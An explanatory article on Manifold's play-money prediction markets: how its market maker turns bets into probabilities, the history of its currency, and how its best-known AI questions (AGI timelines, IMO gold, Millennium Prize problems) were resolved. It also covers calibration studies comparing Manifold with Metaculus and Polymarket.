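# Manifold Markets' AI questions as a forecasting yardstick

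## How Manifold turns bets into a probability

Manifold, formerly Manifold Markets, is a website where anyone can post a question about the future and other users bet on the answer with a play currency called mana (written M or Ṁ). The current price of a bet can be read as a probability, so a question at 30% has about a three in ten chance of YES, according to the betting. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded the site in December 2021 with seed money from the grant program of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the now-collapsed crypto exchange FTX, later provided $1.5 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, provided more than $340,000.

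These funders belong to or are close to two overlapping movements. The rationalists are an online community concerned with sound reasoning and the dangers of AI, and the effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Writers in both movements often quote Manifold's prices on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) as a measure of what informed people expect, and sometimes those prices come from questions with very few traders.

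### The life of a question

Suppose a user wants to know whether a certain AI model will come out before July. She writes the question and its resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as YES, and picks a closing date and an opening probability. She also pays a fee in mana, all of which goes into a pool that other users will trade against. Hardly anyone changes the default opening probability of 50%, so the first number on a new question usually doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) listed 194,347 questions created on Manifold between 2021 and October 2026, and in the samples drawn for closer study, between 90% and 95% had opened at the default.

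A question's creator may bet on it, and did so in about 60% of the sampled questions. Other users can bet at the current price or leave a limit order, which waits until the price reaches a level they choose. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% at most can leave an order to buy NO at 30%, and anyone trying to push the price above that has to fill the order first. Manifold matches each bet with waiting limit orders before sending it to the automated market maker, a formula that can take the other side of a bet when no user is offering to.

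Users can't bet or sell their positions after the closing date unless the creator reopens the question and extends the date. The creator resolves the question separately, as YES, NO, or in unusual cases a percentage between them, and each winning share pays 1 mana. Under Manifold's FAQ, creators may use their own judgment, so they can ask subjective questions, such as whether they will enjoy an event. This also means that one person's interpretation of the criteria normally decides who gets paid on a question about AGI.

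Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases, such as abuse or an outright mistake. They or the staff can also resolve a question N/A, which cancels it, returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit that traders made by selling early. Creators could once do this too, according to Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types*, but they lost that power when the company prepared to introduce cash prizes in 2024. For abandoned questions, Manifold's guidance counts a creator as active if she has bet, commented or opened a question in the past two weeks, and it lets others resolve some questions for their creators when the answer is obvious. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify criteria that turn out to be vague or are overtaken by events, so a question's rules can change while people are betting on it.

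### From bets to a price

The simplest case is a question that opens at 50%, with equal numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool. A YES share pays 1 mana if the question resolves YES and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse, so one of each is always worth exactly 1 mana. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, who ran an experiment in pushing Manifold's prices around, set out the rule: the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares must stay constant through every trade. The probability is

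NO / (YES + NO).

Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, whose product is 10,000, and a user who bets 50 mana on YES. The market maker converts the 50 mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, which brings the pool to 150 of each. It then hands over YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that happens when 66.7 YES shares remain, so the user receives 83.3. The price is now 150 / 216.7, or 69.2%. She paid 0.60 mana a share on average, although the question stood at 50% when she arrived, because each share she bought made the next one dearer. (The sum ignores trading fees.)

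With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same 50 mana buys 97.6 shares and moves the price only to 52.4%. Traders call this resistance liquidity. Pushing the price from 50% to 90% costs 200 mana in the small pool and 2,000 in the large one.

The argument for reading such a price as a probability is that a bettor who cares only about average winnings does best to push the price to her own estimate and stop there. In the small pool, the user above wins 33.3 mana if the answer is YES and loses 50 if it is NO. If she thinks the chance of YES is exactly 69.2%, she expects to gain 7.7 mana on average, and would expect less from a smaller or larger bet. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023) proved a general version of this in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*. They showed that every well-behaved market maker of this family contains a proper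 scoring rule, a scheme of payments under which people earn most, on average, by reporting what they really believe.

Real bettors have limited mana and some caution. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, each trader has 100 mana and logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion. If one such trader believes the chance is 70% and the 1,000-share pool is at 50%, her best bet is about 37 mana, which moves the price to 51.8%. Moving the price to 70% would take about 528 mana, more than five times what she has. Traders' beliefs therefore count toward a Manifold price according to how much they can and will bet, so one rich or reckless trader can count for more than a dozen careful ones.

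Questions that open away from 50% need an amendment to the rule. To open at 33% with 100 mana, the simple version would put 100 YES and 50 NO shares in the pool and leave 50 NO shares with nothing to do. Manifold's version, Maniswap, instead holds

YES^p × NO^(1−p)

constant and sets the probability at

p × NO / (p × NO + (1 − p) × YES).

p starts as the market's opening probability. The second formula gives p when the pool holds equal numbers of both kinds of share, and the formulas reduce to the simple rule when p is one half. Rasooly and Rozzi give the same formula, arranged slightly differently.

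*Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's complaint on the site, confirms that Maniswap still ran the yes-or-no questions in October 2025. Multiple-choice questions keep p fixed at one half and, according to the post, lose part of any liquidity that users add later. In the post's example, adding 1,000 mana to a question with answers at 80%, 10% and 10% raises the value of the pool by only 377 mana.

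### What mana has been worth

Users could never turn mana into cash, but for the first years it had a dollar value. They bought it at 100 mana to the dollar and could donate it at the same rate, and Manifold sent the dollars to a charity they chose. By 16 May 2024 they had raised $316,000 this way, according to Rasooly and Rozzi. The money came from a $500,000 Future Fund grant.

Manifold was also giving away a lot of mana in bonuses and subsidies to keep people playing, and it could have to pay out a dollar for every 100. The company first capped donations at $10,000 a month from January 2024. On 23 April 2024 it announced a tenfold cut in the conversion rate, to 1,000 mana for a dollar. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (Thunberg, 2024) urged users to give before the change. Answering questions under the post, Austin Chen, who had recently left the company, put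 the mana in circulation at roughly $1.2 million, against $1.5 million in the bank. He thought the cut was a bad idea and was trying to talk his co-founders out of it. Stephen Grugett defended it in Manifold's *Why pivot*, saying that users had bought about $130,000 of mana in all, while the company was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations. He denied that the cut was a devaluation, partly because users could still donate their mana at full value before it took effect.

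Users had a one-week grace period, later extended to 15 May. Rasooly and Rozzi found that the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the week after the announcement. At least some traders had therefore been treating their mana as money.

The cut made cash prizes possible. Most US states ban or license gambling but allow prize sweepstakes. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), on Astral Codex Ten, explains that companies use this exception by selling points and giving the customer sweepstakes tokens as a bonus. The customer then gambles the tokens and redeems the winnings. Manifold called its token sweepcash. Under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, staff could give any question a second version for sweepcash bets, open to adults in 46 states. The two versions shared a page, wording and comments, but each had its own bets and price. Manifold's staff resolved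 the sweepcash version, while the question's creator still resolved the mana version. Winners could withdraw $25 or more. A page from this period may therefore show two probabilities for one question, and anyone who quotes one should say which version it comes from.

The experiment ended in early 2025. Manifold let sweepstakes questions closing before 3 March run to their end, settled the others at a percentage, and gave users until 28 March to cash out or donate their balances. In a March update to investors, Manifold blamed disappointing use, a product that had become confusing, and looser federal regulation, which favored established real-money exchanges such as Kalshi. The company, by then three people, went back to play money. It planned to make money from recruiting and sponsored tournaments for tech and finance firms, and to become the leading site for AI forecasting.

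Real-money betting came back only outside Manifold. In February 2026 the company spun off MNX, an exchange for bets on AI company valuations, benchmark results and chip prices, which Digital Today reports has raised $6.4 million. On Manifold, mana was still play money in November 2026. Manifold's page *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, with data from 18 November, offers newcomers 1,000 mana and directs anyone who wants to trade for real money to MNX. Mana's current purchase price is unclear, because the only source is a user's comment that it went from 100 per dollar to 1,000 and back to 100. Sources also disagree on whether users can donate mana to charity. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) says they can, but Manifold's undated FAQ doesn't mention the option, and a question on Manifold with updates from February 2026 treats it as a possible future feature.

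### How Metaculus and Polymarket get their numbers

Metaculus users type in a probability instead of betting, change it as often as they like, and earn points for accuracy once the question resolves. The published figure, the community prediction, is a median of the users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. For instance, the community prediction on Metaculus's *Will real-money betting on Polymarket or Manifold become legal* (2025) was at one point 30%, with a range of 20% to 40% and 1,115 forecasters. Users can't gain influence by staking more, and a forecaster who is very sure can't move the figure further than one who is mildly sure on the same side of the median. Metaculus's staff, not the question's author, normally decide the outcome.

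Polymarket uses real money and an order book, a list of standing offers from traders. If the best offer to buy YES is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 62, the site shows the midpoint, 60%. No formula guarantees a trade, so a question that interests nobody may have no meaningful price. *pm-AMM* (2024), a paper from the crypto investment firm Paradigm, notes that most crypto prediction-market trading goes through order books and suggests that existing market-maker formulas fit such bets poorly. Manifold doesn't need many standing offers because each question's creator pays a fee that funds the pool. To resolve most Polymarket questions, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. The outcome stands unless another person disputes it within a set time. If the dispute persists, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome.

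Real-money and crypto venues also handle far larger sums than Manifold. According to The Defiant's *Two prediction markets shut down hours apart*, trading across 40 of them totaled $14.87 billion over 30 days in summer 2026. Kalshi accounted for 75.7% of that, and Polymarket for most of the rest.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration and the Brier score are two ways to check any of these numbers against what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a site prices ten questions at 30% and three resolve YES, it is calibrated at that level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is YES and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is NO.

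A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. Take 100 questions of which 50 resolve YES:

- A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25.
- A forecaster who gives 90% to all the events that happen and 10% to all those that do not scores 0.01, although her calibration is off, since her 90% events happened every time.

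## The best-known AI questions and how they turned out

### AGI, year by year

Manifold's most quoted AI questions are probably a series by a user called RemNi on whether AGI will arrive before 2024, before 2025 and so on up to 2048. They all define AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task that a human can, including planning, abstract thought, learning quickly and learning from experience. A question resolves YES if someone creates such a system and publicly announces it before 1 January of the year in the title.

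In February 2025 the series stood at 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029, which puts the even-odds point in 2028. The median on Metaculus's main AGI question was then the middle of 2030, and the middle half of its forecasts ran from December 2026 to March 2039. Metaculus asks for something different, though. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* lists its four tests, all of which a single system has to pass:

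- a long Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell the AI from human experts
- assembling a model car from the instructions written for people
- an average of 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects
- 90% at the first attempt on APPS, a set of programming problems

Robotics lagged well behind software in early 2025, so the model car test could delay Metaculus's date by years without affecting RemNi's. But a system might also pass all four Metaculus tests without being able to learn from experience, which would satisfy Metaculus's question but not Manifold's. These differences could shift the gap between the dates in either direction, so a gap of about two years doesn't show that Manifold's traders were two years more optimistic.

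Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during 2025 at 27%, and Kalshi put it at 24%. Manifold had AGI from any lab, by RemNi's definition, at 14%. If OpenAI would only announce a system that met that definition, its announcement should have been less likely than 14%. Either the traders disagreed, or at least 13 points of Polymarket's price reflected the chance that OpenAI would announce a system that fell short of that definition. OpenAI could have done so for publicity. It also had a commercial reason to care about the word, because Microsoft would lose access to its technology once it reached AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

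Then RemNi deleted the account, so nobody could say what "learn quickly" meant. The moderator dreev asked traders under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* what to do, and disclosed a heavy bet on NO. dreev first suggested copying a question that defines AGI by a strict Turing test. Several traders objected that they had bet on a harder standard. One pointed out that labs train their models not to deceive people, so a test of passing for human might resolve YES a year or two late. The next candidate was former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", an AI that employers would choose over a person for jobs done from home. A trader called this too weak as well, since a coding agent could replace a programmer without learning from experience.

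On 2 November 2025 another moderator made dreev's own question, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the baseline for the series. If it resolves NO for a given year and all earlier ones, RemNi's question for that year also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators still have to check RemNi's wording, so a YES on RemNi's question has to meet both definitions. Dreev's definition was still unfinished in the spring of 2025. Dreev was choosing between performance levels called competent, expert and virtuoso, and people were trading on the question despite a warning in capital letters not to trade yet.

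| AGI before | February 2025 | Another date in 2025 | After 2 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14% | 4% | – |
| 2027 | – | 18% | 3% |
| 2028 | 47% | 34% | 15% |
| 2029 | 57% | 52% | 29% |

The middle set of prices comes from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*, which lists the whole series. The later prices come from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, as it stood in February 2026 or later, and from the questions for 2028 and 2029. Only traders keep such prices consistent with each other, and they sometimes fail. In the 2025 list, RemNi's companion series on superintelligence gave 23% before 2029 and 16% before 2030, although superintelligence can't be less likely by the later deadline.

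Some of the fall is due to the fixed deadline, which leaves less time with each passing month. When someone asked under the 2027 question why the price had dropped, one trader blamed fading excitement over o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Another thought people had noticed that moderators would now decide the outcome, and would be more conservative than RemNi. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from the prices.

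The questions on whether AGI would arrive before 2024 and before 2025 resolved NO. The question on AGI before 2026 had already fallen to 1.1% before the moderators' November edit. It cannot have resolved YES, because that would have made the 2027 question a certain YES too, and the 2027 question stood at 3% in February 2026 or later. That same February, a trader posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. Anyone who agreed with the article could still sensibly bet NO, because the outcome depends on how Manifold's moderators read two definitions.

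The Information, a technology news site, reported, apparently in late 2025, that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year, and that Manifold's traders gave AGI before 2036 about a 50% chance. The probability of AGI before 2036 in RemNi's series was 76% at some point in the same year as the report, so a writer looking for "Manifold's forecast" could have found two very different numbers.

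### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, prominent researchers on the dangers of AI, have long disagreed about whether AI will advance smoothly or in leaps. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The contest has two sessions, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

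Austin Chen turned this into a Manifold question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. An early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, still far above both forecasts.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, though they took up to three days on some problems. Manifold's probability that an AI would win gold was around 70% that autumn and reached 85% in early 2025. Leading language models then scored under 5% when researchers tested them on the US Olympiad problems. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, the probability was down to 45%. It apparently fell to about 26% when the contest ended and no lab had reported a result, then jumped to 93% when OpenAI reported one.

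Traders were also betting on how the question would be judged. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest it entered, while Yudkowsky's, after an edit, was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In early 2025 one trader argued on Manifold that a new model could win the bet with the 2024 problems, as long as it hadn't seen them in training. Another replied that such a model would not have existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano then said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. Yudkowsky's end-of-year deadline remained, and Chen said he would accept a YES from either man even if the other disagreed. A trader complained that solutions appear online within a day or so of the contest, so every new model would have trained on them by December. This trader expected AI to fail the real test but wouldn't bet heavily on NO because the two judges might decide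 otherwise.

Christiano eventually posted a long clarification, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported. He would accept proofs in ordinary or formal language, with no partial credit. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and submit one proof per problem, although it could write many and pick the best. "Built before the IMO" meant the software, computers and choice of settings all had to be in place beforehand. A company could not run a hundred systems and report the one that won. He would trust results from attempts made within a week of the contest and be more suspicious of later ones.

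He also said how his 2022 forecast of 8% would have changed under two other readings of the question's title. It would have been 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December, and much higher if it could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

Manifold had by then given up on a cash version of the question, a sweepstakes market it had opened in 2024 and cancelled that December. When a trader asked why it had closed, the answer on Manifold was that the criteria weren't good enough for prize money and that the company had added it "in haste". The cancellation did not affect the mana version, but copies of the question's page from the following months show "resolved N/A" at the top, which a reader could easily mistake for the final outcome.

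OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, each lab's model solved the first five problems for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not arranged official grading and had three former medalists grade its answers instead. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano was right about that problem.

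The mana question evidently resolved YES. A trader who had bought YES at around 20% later reported making a profit of 106 mana and appearing in the trader ranking that Manifold shows under settled questions.

The same medals did not count on Polymarket. The question was whether any AI "gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. Its rules, as recorded by Struct, a site that tracks trades there, named two sources for the answer, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, a prize funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. The Grand Challenge requires a system whose code is public before the contest begins, and the XTX prize is for openly shared models. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private. The last YES shares sold for 0.1 cents and NO shares for 99.9 cents, so the question ended as NO, after about $1 million of trading.

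Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two bodies. Someone who thought a private lab would probably win gold but the prize bodies probably wouldn't recognize it could have bet YES on Manifold and NO on both real-money sites without contradicting themselves. Polymarket kept the two sources when it reissued the question for 2026.

A smaller benchmark question shows the same effect within Manifold. In *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), traders bet on whether outsiders could get a gold-medal performance from a model that at least some of them could use before the contest. Its creator resolved it NO on 29 July because public models had fallen far short in an independent evaluation. A trader objected, citing a new paper's claim of gold-level results from an existing Google model with better prompting. The creator answered that the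 researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. If the same prompts also won gold or came close on the 2026 problems, the creator would admit the error and pay YES bettors double what they would have won.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% at one point, apparently in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. The mathematician Grigori Perelman had solved one by the time a user opened the question. In spring 2026 a narrower question, on whether OpenAI would be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027, was at 3%. The hypothesis is one of the six remaining problems and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

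A result on another of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, came in September 2026, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. By then AI had solved a Millennium problem, in the ordinary sense of the words, three years before the deadline.

The broad question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof or the Clay Institute to accept it, and the paper or submission must show that an AI wrote it. The AI must have produced the whole argument itself. People may build and prompt the system, but they may not add any mathematical insight. A price below 100% after November could therefore reflect doubts about how much people contributed or how quickly journals publish, even among traders who fully accept the proof.

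The 3% price is even harder to interpret as a forecast about AI, because the question required OpenAI to be the first to find a proof, and to do so before 2027. A trader who thought an AI proof quite likely but expected another lab to find it would have bet the same way as one who thought the problem was too hard for AI.

If traders had spread the 31% evenly over the years to 2030, they were giving roughly one chance in ten to an AI solution by November 2026. Many others also doubted that one would come soon. In July 2025, after the Olympiad results, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted by Mowshowitz), 16 months before one arrived.

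A single outcome can refute a forecaster only if they called it impossible or certain, but it can shift trust between forecasters in proportion to the probabilities they gave. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of Olympiad gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky two to one on this evidence alone. If AI had failed, the shift toward Christiano would have been only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano explained this calculation himself in 2022, but he also agreed that people might reasonably adjust less, since neither man had thought very hard about the question.

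Manifold's score on the Olympiad depends on which day's forecast is used. The 85% of early 2025 gives a Brier score of 0.02, the 45% before the contest 0.30, and the 26% just before the announcement 0.55. The later traders' doubts may have been reasonable. The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. On a less favorable set of problems, the same models might have missed gold. Traders also could not see inside the labs, and the result surprised even many of OpenAI's researchers, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025).

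A single surprising result can be better evidence about the world than about the forecaster. Christiano wrote in advance that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformational AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Manifold's traders showed no similar increase. Their price for AGI before 2028 was 47% five months before the gold and 15% some time after November 2025, though by then the moderators had also made it harder for the question to resolve YES.

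## How accurate the prices have been, beside Metaculus and Polymarket

In an August 2026 post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a LessWrong user compared Manifold's prices with the outcomes of its resolved yes-or-no questions. The user had an AI model, Opus 5, collect the prices. The user excluded N/A questions, questions that lasted less than a week and questions with fewer than three traders. The last two filters removed about a third of the data. The user took each remaining question's price three days after it opened, halfway through its life and three days before it resolved.

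The early prices overstated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points on average, and they were too high at every level from long shots to near certainties. The overstatement fell to about 6 points by the markets' midpoint and about 1 point three days before resolution.

### How the AI questions did

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between groups of questions, because some groups are easier than others. If one question in ten resolves YES, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions, against 0.25 for the same method when half resolve YES. In general, always forecasting the base rate b gives an average score of b(1 − b). The Brier skill score measures the improvement on that:

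1 − Brier / (b(1 − b)).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does no better than the base rate gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The post gives skill scores for Manifold's 100 largest tags, including these:

| Tag | Questions | Resolved YES | Skill three days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
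| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| competition-math | 359 | 44.0% | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |

Of the questions with the ai tag, 31.8% resolved YES, and always forecasting that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.217 (lower is better). The traders' scores were about 0.181 three days after a question opened, 0.149 at the midpoint and 0.079 near the end. Their three-day score was only about a sixth better than the score from always forecasting 31.8%.

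Ranking these tags by raw Brier score, where lower is better, would have put some of them in the wrong order. Early prices scored 0.164 on ai-safety questions and 0.172 on openai questions, but their skill on the ai-safety questions was less than half as high. Fewer ai-safety questions resolve YES, so simply forecasting the base rate earns a better Brier score on them.

Traders were better at US politics than at AI questions early on, with a skill score of 0.253 on politics, but by the last few days they were nearly as good at AI questions. They still lagged on competition mathematics, probably because an Olympiad result arrives in a single announcement, so traders may know little more three days before it than a month before.

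The tags overlap, and many questions can depend on the same event, such as one model release. The 4,215 AI questions therefore amount to fewer than 4,215 independent tests, and small differences between the tags may be due to chance.

The post also reports that skill improved as the total traded on a question rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain in the first 1,000. Above 10,000, skill stopped improving or got worse. A commenter suggested that the busiest questions might be the most fun to bet on and the hardest to predict.

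A few days after opening, prices on questions that took a year or more to resolve carried almost no information beyond the base rate. This is the most discouraging result for anyone interested in AI timelines. Near resolution, prices on long-lived questions were more accurate than those on short-lived ones, and the author could not explain why.

### The flaw in the analysis

Another commenter pointed out that the filters use facts nobody has at the time of the forecast. On a question's third day, a trader doesn't know whether it will last a week or how many people will eventually bet on it.

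The minimum lifetime could have produced part of the YES bias. If a question asks whether a lab will release a certain model by July, and the lab releases it on the fifth day, the question resolves YES and drops out of the sample. If the lab never releases it, the question stays open until July and counts as a NO. The filter removes more YES than NO outcomes from questions of this kind, which makes the early prices on the rest look too high. The minimum number of traders can have a similar effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that such filters disproportionately remove questions that resolve quickly.

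The result for year-long questions has the same problem. The post grouped questions by how long they actually lasted, then compared early prices with each group's base rate, a benchmark built with hindsight. A trader in the first week knew neither which group a question would end up in nor what that group's base rate would be.

The author accepted the objection and tried to redo the work with scheduled closing dates, but Manifold overwrites the closing date when a question resolves early, so the original schedule is lost. After more attempts, the author decided to turn the post back into a draft, saying it was hard to remove the hindsight and still compare the same questions at all three times. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

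Chen and colleagues support some of the post's findings, having reached similar results by a different method. Their paper compares questions about users' own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, with questions about outside events. It required two traders per question but no minimum lifetime. For outside events, the last price before closing overstated YES by 0.9 points, close to the post's figure of 1. Those questions opened at 49.4% on average and 41.9% resolved YES, so the opening prices were 7.5 points too high. An early YES bias therefore exists without the one-week filter, although its size after three days is uncertain. The claim about year-long questions has no such support and should be treated as a guess until someone repeats the analysis properly.

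### Does the YES bias apply to AI?

New Year's resolutions may explain much of the bias, according to the post. The tag for 2024 resolutions has 6,082 questions, more than the ai tag, and only 16.3% resolved YES. Its early skill score was −0.277, so a forecaster who answered 16% every time would have easily beaten the traders.

Questions about personal resolutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If traders could not tell which resolutions people would keep, that skill score corresponds to an average price of about 36%, which is 19 points too high. For these questions alone to raise the whole sample's average by 8 points, they would have to make up around 40% of it. Their share must be well below that, because the general politics, technology and sports tags have roughly 15,000 more questions between them.

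Chen and colleagues found a bias specific to personal goals. Final prices on questions about users' own futures overstated YES by 4.4 points and had a Brier score of 0.105, compared with 0.9 points and 0.049 for outside events. Traders were much less willing to bet against people's plans than against outside events or misfortunes that people named. This bias has no obvious counterpart in AI questions, except perhaps where traders are rooting for a particular lab.

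The early bias probably does apply to AI questions, because new questions start at 50% by default and someone has to bet them down. In Chen and colleagues' sample, human traders other than the creator moved outside questions 4.5 points toward NO during the first day, not enough to close a 7.5-point gap. Under a third of resolved AI questions ended as YES, so an AI question that opens at 50% starts about 18 points too high on average.

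This is an inference from the base rate, since neither analysis reports calibration for AI questions separately. It also applies to new questions with few bets, not to established ones. The price on the established Olympiad question was too low shortly before it resolved YES, so subtracting 8 points from every AI price on Manifold would have made that forecast worse.

### Metaculus and Manifold

The best-known direct comparison dates from 2023. A Metaculus employee looked at 64 resolved yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. For each question, the employee averaged each site's Brier score over the period when the question was open on both. Metaculus's community prediction did better overall, scoring 0.084 to 0.107 for Manifold's price, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions.

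The difference on those questions was too large to put down to chance if each question counts as a separate test, but many concerned the war in Ukraine, so their outcomes were related. The person who ran the bot chose the questions by personal preference, mainly from Metaculus's effective-altruism category and news about Ukraine. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on them, and some of the Manifold copies may have had fewer than ten trades. The result is good evidence that little-traded questions in Manifold's early days were less accurate than Metaculus questions with many forecasters, but it is weak evidence about later periods.

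A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Brier scores of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. A frequent Manifold user replied that the two sites were answering different questions. Metaculus selects and edits its questions, while Manifold's include "Will I lift weights today?", an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The critic answered that Manifold already leaves thinly traded questions out of its score. That is true, but it does not make the remaining questions comparable to Metaculus's.

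The sites also calculate their scores differently. Manifold's *Calibration* page, which once showed a Brier score of 0.174, uses a sample of trades on questions with at least 15 traders. A question with a thousand trades therefore counts far more than one with twenty, and a bad bet counts even if someone corrects it a minute later. Metaculus lets readers choose when to score a forecast, which can change the score considerably. In the discussion under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a 2023 analysis, one reader got 0.092 for the community prediction at resolution, while the author got 0.126 for about the same set of questions averaged over all times.

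AI was a weak subject for Metaculus too. The same analysis gave its community prediction a Brier score of 0.237 on AI, barely better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score over all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI was 0.207. In simulations its staff ran, a perfectly calibrated community prediction still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The AI questions may simply have been hard, with many true probabilities close to 50%.

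Forecasts made further ahead were worse. Metaculus's community prediction on AI scored 0.240 on 21 questions six months before resolution, and 0.254 on 13 questions a year before. These samples are tiny, but the scores are consistent with the disputed Manifold result that early prices on long-running questions are barely informative.

The 0.149 that Manifold's AI questions scored at their midpoint doesn't show that Manifold is now ahead of Metaculus, which scored 0.207. The two scores cover different questions, and most of the Manifold ones probably resolved after Metaculus did its count.

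### Matching questions across sites

*Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, describes a larger attempt at a fair comparison. The resulting site, Brier.fyi, links questions on Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi that ask the same thing. By mid-2025 it had linked 931 questions, and no platform was a clear winner. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold ranked low enough that Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved" and hoped the team would find out why.

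Ryan Kidd, a donor to the project, had asked for a page on the accuracy of AI forecasts. He worried that forecasts on the long-term AI questions he cared about most might differ in accuracy from those on the short questions that had already closed, and wasabipesto agreed.

In 2025 an undergraduate planned a stricter test of Polymarket against Manifold and opened a Manifold question on the result, *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* The plan was to find at least 150 pairs of questions with identical criteria, covering sports, politics, economics, crypto and awards, then compare prices a week before resolution and check whether Polymarket's lead was larger than chance would produce. At one point traders gave a 55% chance that it would be. The early data included some Manifold questions that had stayed mispriced because few people were watching them, and some mistakes by the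 student, who had paired a 2024 interest-rate decision with one from 2023. The outcome doesn't seem to be public.

There appears to be no matched comparison of these sites on AI questions alone. The closest evidence is Metaculus's lead on science questions, but the science category may include few questions about AI models.

### Polymarket by subject and time

Researchers have studied Polymarket in more detail than Manifold, partly because a public blockchain records every trade. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, covers 188,509 resolved yes-or-no questions and finds a Brier skill score of 0.398, ranging from 0.264 for sports to 0.565 for politics. These averages pool daily prices from throughout each question's life, so they can't be compared directly with the three Manifold snapshots. The thesis also finds that prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events happen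 less often than their prices imply and likely events happen more often. This error is larger when more time remains before resolution.

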